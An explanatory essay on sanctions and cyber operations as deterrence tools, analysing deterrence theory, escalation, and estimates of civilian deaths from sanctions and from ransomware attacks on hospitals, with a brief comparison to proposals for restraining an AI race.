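# Sanctions and cyber operations as instruments of deterrence: civilian harm, escalation, and the comparison with an AI race

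## What are these tools, and how are they meant to deter?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or assets that governments impose to change another government's behaviour. Cyber operations use computer access to spy on, disrupt or destroy another party's systems. Governments use both to try to restrain rivals without fighting them.

Sanctions are older than cyber operations. *Between War and Words* (Connolly, 2023) traces them from the British blockade of the First World War, through the Covenant of the League of Nations, to Article 41 of the UN Charter, the basis for Security Council sanctions today. In its first 45 years, the Council imposed sanctions only twice, on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and on South Africa in 1977. Since the end of the Cold War, it has created at least twenty sanctions regimes, and national governments and regional bodies have added many more. By Connolly's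 figures, sanctions covered less than 1% of American trade in 1960 and 13% in 2019. Cyber operations are only a few decades old, and governments keep much of their history secret.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterring a government means discouraging it from an act, either by making it expect to lose more than it gains or by making the act unlikely to succeed. The first is deterrence by punishment. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, compares it to a householder who installs an alarm and puts up a sign about it. A burglar may still get in, but has to consider the consequences. The second is deterrence by denial, which Swan's book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates with a driver who leaves no valuables in the car. The driver threatens nobody, but a thief has little to gain by breaking the window. Both terms date from 1960, according to the Royal Australian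 Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025).

Punishment is the more familiar idea, but *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American policy institute RAND, argues that it loses force against an opponent with more at stake than the side making the threat. Such an opponent will put up with more pain and may doubt that the other side cares enough to carry out the threat. The study therefore recommends backing any threat of punishment with visible means of denial.

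Compellence is the use of threats or pain to make a government change something it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt the military operations they had begun after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal.

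Compelling is usually harder than deterring, for reasons that Schelling set out. The side making a deterrent threat can wait, because the other side has to make the first move. The compelling side must move first and often has to keep up the punishment until the target gives way, so it needs a punishment it can itself sustain for that long. It must set a deadline, since a target with unlimited time has no reason to act. It must also specify how much is enough, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. Biddle adds that compellence makes it harder for the target to save face. A government that holds back from attacking can say it never meant to attack, and nobody can prove otherwise, whereas giving way to compellence is a public act.

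Sanctions can be used for both deterrence and compellence. Threatening sanctions before an invasion is deterrence. Imposing them after an invasion to make the troops withdraw is compellence, with all its difficulties. Any remaining deterrent effect is on other governments considering a similar invasion. A Carnegie Endowment (2010) commentary on Iran's nuclear programme defended sanctions on both grounds, arguing that they would raise the cost of enriching uranium and show that the major powers were prepared to enforce the rules.

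### When a threat works

Some small numbers help here. Suppose a government would gain 10 units, on some scale of its own, by seizing a neighbour's port. It thinks sanctions would cost it 20 units, and it puts the chance that anyone will really impose them at 80%. It keeps the port either way. The threat deters if

**probability of punishment × pain > gain**

The expected pain from sanctions is 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is more than the gain of 10. Seizing the port would leave the government 6 units worse off on average, so it doesn't. If it had put the chance of sanctions at 40%, the expected pain would have been 8, and the seizure would have left it 2 units better off on average. Sanctions deter the government only if it thinks their chance is above 50%. These figures are adapted from an example in Vick's *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (1983), a RAND paper on nuclear attack.

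Denial lowers the right-hand side of the formula, the expected gain. If the neighbour's defences give the seizure only an even chance of success, the port's expected value is 5, and any probability of sanctions above 25% is enough to deter the seizure.

The second condition is that compliance must end the pain or keep it from starting. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only because it implies the promise "And if you stop I won't." The harm has to be "avoidable by accommodation", as Schelling put it in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Suppose the government considering seizing the port believes there is a 40% chance of sanctions even if it leaves the port alone. Seizing the port now adds only (0.8 − 0.4) × 20 = 8 units to the pain it already expects, which is less than the gain of 10. The sanctions no longer deter, even though they are as severe and as likely to follow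 a seizure as before. Biddle likewise concludes that coercion in general fails to win concessions from a target that will suffer either way or has already suffered all it can. Sanctions that nobody expects to be lifted have the same problem, however severe they are.

Vick was rightly wary of the formula. National leaders do not make such calculations, and the numbers that theorists put in are arbitrary. People also seem to treat very small probabilities as zero, as air passengers do when they board a flight. A terrible punishment that hardly anyone believes in may therefore deter nobody, even though under the formula a 1% chance of losing 2,000 units deters as much as a certain loss of 20. Finally, an outsider cannot tell how much pain the target will tolerate. In Vick's example, North Vietnam took several times the casualties that American forces did and still won.

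For sanctions, the pain in the formula is only what the government feels, which may be a small part of what its population suffers. A ruler who can shift the harm onto the public is hard to deter by hurting the country.

### Sanctions and export controls

Comprehensive sanctions cut off most trade and finance with a whole country. The West African bloc ECOWAS imposed economic and financial sanctions of this kind on Niger after the July 2023 coup. Targeted sanctions apply to named people, firms or goods. Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* lists five main types in UN practice: diplomatic measures, travel bans, asset freezes, arms embargoes and bans on particular commodities. UN Missions' *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions* describes the UN's shift away from sanctions on entire nations and towards targeted ones.

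Financial sanctions are defined by their means and can vary widely in breadth. The *UK financial sanctions general guidance* from OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, defines them as limits on financial services or restrictions on access to markets, funds and economic resources. Freezing one official's bank account is a financial sanction, and so is shutting a large part of a country's economy out of foreign capital markets, which can come close to a comprehensive sanction in its effects. Britain's measures against Russia go beyond asset freezes in this way, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for Russia*.

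Export controls are rules that deny a country particular goods or technologies, such as advanced AI chips. Pinsent Masons' *The UK sanctions regime* explains that Britain runs them through a separate office, the Export Control Joint Unit in the trade department. Sanctions and export controls overlap, since an arms embargo is a sanction that works by stopping exports. But a sanction is usually meant to hurt the target until it changes course, while an export control can work even if the target never changes its mind, because it withholds parts the target needs. In the terms above, most sanctions are punishment and most export controls are denial.

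### Cyber operations and physical attacks

The effects of a cyber operation matter more here than the technique. In cyber espionage against an electricity company, for example, an intruder copies files without interrupting the power supply. Disruption cuts the power for some hours but leaves the equipment intact. Destruction ruins something the company has to replace, perhaps a transformer that takes months to build. The boundaries are not sharp, because wiping the company's records breaks no machinery but may destroy the records permanently.

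A bomb or a missile can put the same power station out of action, with much the same effect on customers who lose electricity. But it also kills people nearby, and the damage is immediately visible and seldom reversible. A cyber operation may leave no visible damage, and the victim may take a long time to work out who was responsible, or even that there was an attack.

Secrecy makes deterrence harder, though. The target has to know what to avoid doing and be promised relief if it complies, and an unexplained blackout does neither. *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (2021), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, argues that the logic of punishment, inherited from nuclear deterrence, is poorly suited to defence in cyberspace and that denial suits it better. An operation can also simply wreck a rival's project. Schelling called this brute force, because it requires no decision from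 the victim. It deters only if rivals expect it beforehand and decide the project is not worth starting.

### Escalation

Either tool can make a conflict worse. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. The RAND researchers count an increase as escalation only if at least one side believes it has crossed a significant threshold. The amount of destruction is a poor guide to where these thresholds are. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. Meanwhile, American submarines crippled Japan's economy by sinking its merchant ships, though no single sinking marked a new phase of the war. Economic pressure can build up in the same way, without anyone having to decide at any point whether it has gone too far.

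Deliberate escalation is meant to gain an advantage or send a signal, and the remedy for it is deterrence. Germany chose unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate, which brought the United States into the war against it.

Inadvertent escalation comes from an act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for one target because they were the practical option. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced these missiles before in that conflict, saw their use as a major escalation. Clear statements about thresholds reduce this risk but do not eliminate it, because governments do not always know how they will react to an act until it happens. Cyber operations seem especially easy to misread, because an intruder who only wants to read a power company's files can look very much like one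 who is preparing to cut the power.

Accidental escalation results from a simple mistake, such as a pilot bombing the wrong building or straying over a border. Training and discipline are the main protection against it.

Wars rarely begin without a decision by political leaders, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*. Incidents caused by mistakes or misreadings can still push a crisis to the point where leaders make that decision.

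### Between words and war

Kofi Annan, as UN Secretary-General, called sanctions a "necessary middle ground between war and words". Article 41 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to interrupt trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations without using armed force. Even talk of considering "all measures" may bring the parties to a conflict into dialogue, according to UN News' *UN sanctions*. In *All member states must recognise and respect*, a speech to the Council as British ambassador, Rycroft said that sanctions turn the Council's words into action but are "not our first resort". The United States, the heaviest user of sanctions, has by Connolly's account admitted to treating them as a first resort.

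Slow pressure appeals to governments partly because it gives the other side no obvious moment to hit back. Schelling compared it to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped their supplies, and they left. Schelling observed that nobody dies from the *initial* effects of a blockade. Shortages can kill later, however. Cyber operations appeal to governments for similar reasons, since no troops cross a border, the damage may be reversible, and the attacker may be unknown.

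The line between sanctions and war has long been unclear. When John Maynard Keynes advised the League of Nations on its sanctions, he preferred giving financial help to the victim of an attack. He warned that measures against the aggressor might not work and might not be "easily distinguished from acts of war".

Plans to restrain advanced AI now draw on the same tools. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) combine export controls on AI chips with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) prefer an internationally agreed halt and look to chip controls to enforce it. Any civilian deaths and added risk of a wider war from these tools must be weighed against the dangers of the alternative, in which states race to build the most powerful AI with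 no binding international limits.

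## How do economic sanctions harm civilians, and how many die?

Economic sanctions kill indirectly, by making a country poorer and by cutting off goods that its hospitals, farms and waterworks need. The victims die of pneumonia, diarrhoea or heart disease, as they might have done anyway, so nobody can count them from death certificates. Researchers instead estimate how many people would have died without the sanctions and subtract that from the actual number of deaths. The result, called excess deaths, depends heavily on how accurate that estimate is.

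### How the harm reaches civilians

The harm usually starts with lost exports. A country that cannot sell its oil or minerals earns less foreign currency, and its government, which may get much of its revenue from those sales, has less to spend on clinics and clean water. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, published by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank critical of sanctions, collects estimates of Venezuela's losses. The fall in oil output after American financial sanctions began in 2017 cost the country an estimated $13 billion to $21 billion a year.

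Estimates of the average economic damage vary widely. *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2020) compared countries under sanctions with countries that had only been threatened with them. This comparison is sensible because a government that provokes even a threat is often already in trouble. It found that income per head fell by 2.8% over the first two years of sanctions and had not recovered three years after they ended. An earlier study by two of the same economists, which CEPR cites, put the cumulative loss at 13% for American sanctions and 26% for UN sanctions.

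With less foreign currency, importers buy less, and some shortages do far more damage than the value of the missing goods suggests. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), a review sponsored by the World Health Organization (WHO), lists reported shortages of laboratory chemicals, chlorine for water, fertiliser, barium for X-rays and parts for ambulances. A waterworks may need only a few truckloads of chlorine, but without them it can spread cholera through a city. People also turn to worse substitutes, as when some Cubans accidentally poisoned themselves by using caustic soda in place of soap.

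Iran ran short of medicine under sanctions, even though selling it medicine remained legal. From late 2011, the United States and Europe tightened their sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, and Europe stopped buying its oil. The shortages affected 73 drugs, 32 of them on the WHO's list of essential medicines, although a standing American licence covered 70 of the 73. One American company had every licence it needed to ship $60 million of a drug that stops patients from rejecting a transplanted liver, but no bank would handle the payment. Importers reportedly had trouble getting shipping insurance too.

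Iranian factories could not fill the gap, because they import ingredients. Pinna Pintor and colleagues describe a study that tracked national supplies of 26 medicines and found that 13 became scarcer. Imported medicines and those made in Iran with imported ingredients were affected most. A survey of Tehran pharmacies found much the same for asthma drugs. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* (Yazdi-Feyzabadi et al., 2024), a review of 59 studies, also reports higher prices in Iran for cancer tests and chemotherapy.

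The effect on Iranian patients is less certain. One study of people with epilepsy found no significant change in how reliably they took their medicine. A later one, under renewed American sanctions, found that patients on imported drugs were more likely to report shortages and seizures. Patients with haemophilia and thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders, did worse than would be expected from earlier trends. Most of these studies compare the years before and after sanctions tightened, so anything else that changed in Iran at the time could explain part of the difference. The question still matters because UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025, as Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* notes.

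How much a population suffers also depends on its own government. Haiti and Cuba kept infant mortality falling under sanctions with food supplements, health education and the promotion of breastfeeding, although older children in Haiti did worse. Other governments shift the harm onto people with less power. Field reports collected by Pinna Pintor and colleagues suggest that Iran and Serbia-Montenegro changed their subsidies in ways that favoured well-connected drug companies. In Iran, rural households and those on low and middle incomes were among the most likely to fall into poverty, while public-sector workers were among the least likely. In one cross-country study, governments under sanctions also cut their spending on disaster preparedness by 8% to 18%, perhaps because few people notice such a cut until a disaster happens.

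Governments sometimes intend the hardship that sanctions cause. In February 2019 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said that things were "much worse for the Iranian people" and that this would lead them to rise up and change their government's behaviour.

### Exemptions and overcompliance

Nearly all sanctions now come with humanitarian exemptions, which permit trade in food and medicine and the work of aid agencies. The broadest is Resolution 2664, which the UN Security Council passed in December 2022. Before then, an aid agency that paid a port fee to a ministry run by a sanctioned minister might have broken an asset freeze. The resolution permits such payments under the UN's asset freezes if they are necessary for humanitarian aid or basic human needs, but banks can still refuse to process them. It does not cover sanctions that governments impose independently, although the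 United States added similar licences to many of its sanctions programmes later that month.

Permitted trade with a sanctioned country often fails because banks won't handle it. This is a form of overcompliance, in which banks and firms refuse even permitted business for fear of penalties. The formula for deterrence explains why. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank would earn $3,000 for handling a $1 million payment for insulin. Its lawyers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some part of the deal will turn out to break the rules, and the fine would be $5 million. The expected fine is $5,000, so the bank declines, even though the sanctions were never meant to stop the sale. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, the bank could expect to come out $500 ahead, but checking the buyer, the shipper and the hospital might easily cost more than that.

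About 200 foreign banks and financial institutions have stopped doing business in Cuba since 2021, when the United States designated the country a state sponsor of terrorism. The figure comes from *Impact of economic sanctions on child health in Cuba* (Escobedo, de Armas and colleagues, 2026), a commentary strongly critical of American policy. A Swiss bank paid a $3 million fine in 2024. American companies may apply for a licence to sell medicine to Cuba, but the US government rarely issues one. It also bars the sale to Cuba of foreign-made ventilators and dialysis machines with 10% or more American parts.

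Restrictions on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, can also keep medical supplies from civilians. Pinna Pintor and colleagues cite two cases in which the claimed military use was baseless. Officials refused Cuba spare parts for breast X-ray machines because of a supposed risk of "medical terrorism", and blocked nitroglycerine paste for Iraqi heart patients in the mistaken belief that it could help in making bombs.

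CEPR objects to the word "overcompliance" because it lets governments blame banks for the effects of vague rules and heavy fines. That seems fair. A regulator that wanted banks to handle medicine payments could promise not to punish honest mistakes, and after thirty years of the same complaints, it should be able to foresee what happens otherwise. As Pinna Pintor told Think Global Health, "Whether consequences are intended or not, they can now be expected".

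Aid agencies face the same obstacles as importers. Where the state runs the clinics, a ban on dealing with officials can stop an agency from delivering supplies that the sanctions explicitly allow. Exemptions also don't replace lost income, so a country that had lost half its export earnings would probably buy less medicine even if every bank cooperated.

### Iraq's child deaths

The most famous figures for deaths from sanctions were false. The Security Council placed a near-total embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by the mid-1990s campaigners and officials were quoting a figure of half a million dead children. That figure came from a 1995 survey in Baghdad, and one of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi, could not reproduce the result when she went back to check. A much larger survey in 1999, which Iraq's government carried out with UNICEF, appeared to show that deaths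 of under-fives in the centre and south of the country had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s.

Researchers disagreed about the death toll in Iraq. One team estimated that the Gulf War and the sanctions killed 380,000 to 480,000 children under five in 1991–98, while another found no more than 68,000 excess deaths in 1991–96. Both estimates appear in *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi data from 2000.

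*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compared the results of the 1999 survey with those of several surveys done after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003. Women's answers about the same years in the later surveys showed no large, lasting rise in child deaths. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the 1999 survey to turn foreign opinion against the embargo.

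The fraud doesn't show that the embargo was harmless. One study that does not depend on the 1999 survey found that child mortality had already risen in the few months between the start of the sanctions and the start of the bombing in January 1991. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a 2003 analysis by the country's health ministry, which reported that health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. It is hard to say how much of that fall was due to the embargo and how much to the war or Saddam.

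Pinna Pintor and colleagues excluded four studies from their review because they relied on surveys later implicated in fraud. Of the 27 others that estimated an effect on health, 21 found consistent harm, two found the opposite and four had mixed results. This is good evidence that sanctions tend to damage health, but much weaker evidence about the number of deaths, since nearly all the studies had serious flaws and only one used the kind of natural comparison that can come close to an experiment.

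### The estimate of 564,000 deaths a year

A global figure arrived in 2025. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, used data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They counted sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the UN, and looked at death rates in seven overlapping age groups from newborns to people aged 60–80. For each group they estimated

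**ln(death rate) = γ × sanctions + β × controls + country effect + year effect + error**

The sanctions variable is 1 in years when a country is under sanctions and 0 otherwise, so γ is the change in mortality that accompanies sanctions. The country effect accounts for permanent features of a country, such as its climate, and the year effect accounts for changes that happen everywhere at once, such as a new vaccine. This fixed-effects model compares each country's sanctioned years with its other years, after allowing for the worldwide trend. The controls include income per head, girls' schooling, democracy and war.

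They then used four methods to check whether sanctions cause the deaths:

- Entropy balancing gives more weight to the unsanctioned cases that most resemble the sanctioned ones on the measured characteristics.
- An event study follows mortality before and after sanctions begin, to see whether it was already rising.
- A Granger test asks whether sanctions help to predict later deaths, and whether future sanctions "predict" present deaths, which would suggest that the causation runs the other way.
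- An instrument is something that makes sanctions more likely but has no other effect on mortality, so that it can stand in for a random draw. Theirs was how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States and a group of European countries.

Being under sanctions of any type raised mortality by 8.4 log points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 13.0), or about 8.8%, among under-fives and by 2.4 log points among people aged 60–80. A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithmic scale. The event study found no significant difference in mortality in the three years before sanctions and a growing difference afterwards. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was 5.9 log points higher in the first three years, 8.3 in the next three and 10.0 after that. The Granger test also suggested that sanctions led to deaths, rather than the reverse.

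Rodríguez and colleagues converted rates into deaths by estimating how many people would have died in each country without sanctions. If 10,000 young children die in a sanctioned country, an effect of 8.4 log points means that about 9,200 would have died anyway and the sanctions killed about 800. Adding up these differences for 2012–21 gave an estimate of 564,258 deaths a year (interval 367,838 to 760,677) from unilateral sanctions, those that the United States or the EU imposed without the UN. Battles killed about 106,000 people a year in the same period, and some estimates of all war deaths, including civilians, are around half a million a year.

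They detected no effect of UN sanctions.

### Which countries make up the total?

The sanctioned countries behind the figure of 564,258 deaths seem to include China. Those deaths are 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, so about 15.7 million people die in those countries each year, more than a quarter of the world's deaths. Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Syria, Cuba, North Korea, Myanmar, Sudan, Zimbabwe and Afghanistan together have only about 4 million. Other poor countries under sanctions could add a few million more, but the total is very hard to reach without China, where about 10 million people die each year. Rodríguez and colleagues also put the share of the world economy under unilateral sanctions at 24.7% in 2010–22, which would be hard to reach without China too.

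The total may include China, but the sanctions on China were mild. The EU's sanctions consist of an arms embargo that dates from the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and each member state interprets it for itself, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sanctions against China*. Only two of the American sanctions from 1989 were still in force by 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016). One suspended funding from a government agency that supported American investment abroad, and the other restricted exports of weapons and police equipment. The United States has since added measures over Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Chinese military companies. These sanctions seem unlikely to have killed many Chinese children, and China's child mortality roughly halved between 2012 and 2021.

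Token sanctions on a very large country can add many deaths to the estimated death toll because the sanctions variable is yes-or-no. The Global Sanctions Database, which Rodríguez and colleagues used, distinguishes arms embargoes and travel bans from restrictions on trade and finance. But their figure for unilateral sanctions covers all of these, and a country under any of them scores 1. They estimate an average effect across countries, then multiply it by population to calculate deaths.

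At 3.6%, China's share would be about 360,000 deaths a year. Its true share in the calculation is probably nearer 200,000, because many Chinese deaths occur in old age, where the estimated effect is smaller, and the age groups stop at 80. With this rough correction, the total without China would be between 200,000 and 360,000. The published interval does not account for the problem, because it reflects only the statistical uncertainty in the estimated effects.

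The United States has had sanctions on Cuba since 1962, so the data include no unsanctioned Cuban years for comparison. Cuba's record therefore adds nothing to the model's estimate of the effect of sanctions. The total still includes deaths in Cuba, calculated at the average rate for the other countries.

### Are the sanctions to blame?

Governments impose sanctions in response to events that can themselves harm civilians. If a coup both wrecks the health service and prompts sanctions, deaths may rise just as the sanctions begin, and an event study may show no earlier increase. Rodríguez and colleagues control for war and democracy, but a yes-or-no variable for war does not distinguish a border skirmish from the destruction of a capital. Unlike Gutmann and colleagues in their work on income, they did not compare sanctioned countries with countries only threatened with sanctions.

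An arms embargo or a travel ban should harm infants much less than a ban on oil exports. Yet in the full results from Rodríguez and colleagues, non-economic sanctions raise under-five mortality by 8.4 log points and economic ones by 7.5. Countries often face both kinds at once, which might explain the similarity. But when both go into the same regression, economic sanctions still account for only 5.2 log points, and non-economic ones for a borderline-significant 4.5. In a separate comparison that is more favourable to the study, arms embargoes have a small and insignificant effect, while all other sanctions have a large one. On balance, part of the estimated effect probably comes from whatever led to the sanctions.

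The size of the effect is also a little surprising. In a 1996 paper, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that a 10% fall in income raises child mortality by roughly 2% to 4%. The 2.8% fall in income that Gutmann's team found would then raise it by about 1%, and even a 13% fall would raise it by only 3% to 5%. The 8.8% is in addition to this, because the model holds income constant, so shortages of medicine, cuts in public health and similar effects would have to account for all of it. They might in a country like Iraq in the 1990s, but 8.8% seems high as an average over every kind of sanction.

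The instrument was meant to deal with hidden causes, but it is itself open to question because a government that votes against the United States may also get less aid and investment, and either could raise mortality without any sanctions. Aid is the more serious concern. Rodríguez and colleagues do not count aid suspensions as sanctions, and they cite a study that found these suspensions raised maternal and infant deaths. They argue that foreign policy has no obvious effect on health at home and that most of their results survive controls for trade and economic policy, but neither argument resolves the concern about aid.

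For under-fives, the instrumental-variable estimates are also three to five times larger than the main ones. For economic sanctions, the estimated effect is 38.5 log points, a 47% rise in mortality. These estimates may be larger because they reflect the most hostile and severe sanctions, or because they include other consequences of a bad relationship with Washington. For unilateral sanctions, the source of the 564,258 figure, the instrumental-variable estimates are statistically significant only for newborns and infants, and the estimated effect on working-age adults is close to zero.

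The authors' backgrounds and funding are also good reasons to check the study carefully, but they don't make it wrong. CEPR funded the research and employs Weisbrot, who argued in the Los Angeles Times (2025) that governments prefer sanctions to war because the deaths are less visible. Rodríguez owns a consultancy on Venezuela, directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has served as an expert witness in litigation involving the country. He and Rendón finished the paper after their paid work for CEPR had ended. The authors have published their data, which makes the study easier to check.

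The annual death toll from sanctions seems more likely to be in the low hundreds of thousands than half a million, and it could be lower still if other factors caused many of the deaths attributed to sanctions. Even 100,000 deaths a year would be about as many as battles caused annually in the same decade.

### UN sanctions and the case of Iran

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern for UN sanctions. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier found in *Sanctioned to Death?* (2021) that UN sanctions reduce life expectancy by 1.2 years for men and 1.4 for women, while American sanctions reduce it by only 0.4 and 0.5. In *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to *The Lancet Global Health*, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) pointed out the conflicting findings and asked for a direct comparison of the different kinds of sanctions.

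These findings conflict less than they appear to. For children under five, the 2025 study's estimate of the effect of UN sanctions is close to zero, but its margin of about 11 log points either way means the effect could be as large as the 8.4 points estimated for sanctions in general. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out serious harm. The UN's record also combines the crushing embargo on Iraq with much narrower measures from later years, so an average of the two describes neither. The UN and the United States also tend to choose different targets, which makes the effects of their sanctions difficult to compare.

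Iran is harder to reconcile with a large average effect. It has faced some of the longest and broadest sanctions in the world, but Majdzadeh (2026), in the short letter *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, sees no clear break in its life expectancy when sanctions tightened or eased. The letter cites a twenty-year study of 28 indicators that found no clear and stable effect on many of the main causes of death, but did find repeated pressure on the price and supply of medicine, continuity of treatment and household budgets.

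His explanation is that Iran's health system and families absorbed much of the damage. A family that sells its car to pay for chemotherapy is worse off, but nobody has died. He recommends that governments watch for medicine shortages and interrupted treatments, because by the time life expectancy falls it is too late to prevent the harm. This is sensible advice, though absorbed harm is very difficult to distinguish from harm that was smaller than expected. Iran's experience is at least evidence against the idea that severe sanctions always produce a visible rise in deaths.

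### Venezuela

Venezuela's income per head fell by 72% between 2012 and 2020, according to *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (Rodríguez, 2022). There is disagreement about how much of this collapse American sanctions caused. The first important sanctions, in August 2017, cut the government off from new borrowing.

Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs claimed in 2019 that sanctions had killed more than 40,000 people in Venezuela in 2017–18. *Impact of the 2017 sanctions on Venezuela*, a reply published by Brookings, points out that they had no proper estimate of what would have happened without sanctions. It also points out that most of the decline in living conditions came before the 2017 sanctions. Between 2013 and 2016, food imports fell by 71%, imports of medicine and medical equipment fell by 68%, and infant mortality rose by 44%. These objections are strong enough to discredit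 the figure of 40,000, but the reply leaves open whether sanctions made things worse from 2017 on.

Some defenders of US policy even argued that sanctions had helped. In 2021 the Venezuelan consultancy Anova reported that food and medicine imports improved after August 2017, supposedly because sanctions forced the government to loosen its controls on the economy. Rodríguez found that the improvement disappeared once he corrected two errors. Anova had left out about four-fifths of the country's food imports. It had also fitted a straight line in dollars to a falling series, and such a line eventually predicts negative imports.

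Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) make the latest version of the argument. By Rodríguez's account, they claim that Venezuela's economy would have shrunk about 6 percentage points a year faster without sanctions. In his reply, *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, he calculates that output would then have fallen by 98%, to $107 per person, less than half the level of the poorest country on earth. No economy on record has fallen that far. If he describes their projection correctly, it is a very poor guide to what would have happened without sanctions.

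Both sides struggle to estimate how Venezuela's collapsing economy would have fared without sanctions. Comparisons within the country are more convincing. Oil ventures that could still borrow abroad before August 2017 lost more output afterwards than those that had already lost access to credit, and sanctions explain about 46% of their loss, according to research reported by CEPR. This suggests that sanctions did real damage to the industry that paid for most of Venezuela's imports, but it is little help in estimating deaths. In January 2019, the United States went further and banned trade with the state oil company. The national security adviser, John Bolton, expected the ban to cost Venezuela $11 billion a year in exports. The estimate of 40,000 deaths covers only a period before the ban.

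## How do cyber operations and attacks on infrastructure harm civilians?

Sanctions weaken a country over years, whereas a cyber operation can shut down a hospital's computers in minutes. But both kill mostly indirectly. For example, a stroke patient may die because the shutdown delayed a scan.

Cyber operations can harm civilians in three ways. People may lose a service they depend on, such as a hospital or the power supply. That failure may then cause others. For example, when the power fails, water pumps stop, and mobile phone masts stop working once their batteries run down. Malicious code may also spread to computers the attackers didn't mean to reach. Bombs and missiles also cut off services and cause cascading failures, often far more thoroughly, but they don't spread from one target to another as code can.

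### Hospitals without computers

The best measurements of harm to civilians come from criminal ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They found that hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and took up to three weeks to recover. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%.

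*Hacked to Pieces*, an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, reports 74 attacks that hit 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Emergency departments received 26% fewer patients by ambulance in the first week, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Staff at one hospital chain went back to paper and could not see patients' files or X-rays.

Patients who were in bed on the day of an attack were sicker to begin with, because most people with short, simple stays had gone home. To account for this when estimating the effect on deaths, Neprash and colleagues compared those in bed with patients who had left the same hospital in the previous five weeks, then made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. Their appendix shows that at these other hospitals, patients still in bed were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than those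 who had left. At the attacked hospitals the gap was about 4 points, so the estimated effect of the attack is roughly 1.2 points. Adjusting for age, illness and treatment raises it to 1.27 points, against an average death rate of 3.7%, which gives the 34% increase. Using hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison gives the 38% increase.

That is 13 or 14 extra deaths for every 1,000 inpatients, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23. The draft found no similar rise when it counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Some of these patients might have died within weeks anyway, or delays might have kept people in hospital who would otherwise have died at home. In a 2023 article for the health news site STAT, the same researchers estimated that the attacks had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients in six years, far fewer than even the lowest plausible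 death toll from sanctions.

Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients the attacked ones could not treat, and the study found no significant increase in deaths there. AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed* describes a smaller study, from the University of California San Diego, that found worse outcomes at hospitals near a hospital group that criminals attacked in May 2021. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so a few unlucky cases could explain much of the drop. Distance may matter more in rural areas, where the next hospital can be an hour away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* reports that admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals in the first week, nearly as much as at urban ones.

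These results apply only in part to state operations. They suggest that losing computers is dangerous even when a hospital has power and staff, whoever the attacker is, but they can't show how severe a state's operation would be. A criminal wants the hospital to recover once it pays, while a state that wants to do damage has no reason to help it recover. A state could also attack every hospital in a city at once, leaving none nearby to take diverted ambulances. But it might avoid hospitals altogether, because they have little military value or because it fears retaliation. Criminals choose their victims for money, so their choices don't show which targets a state would choose.

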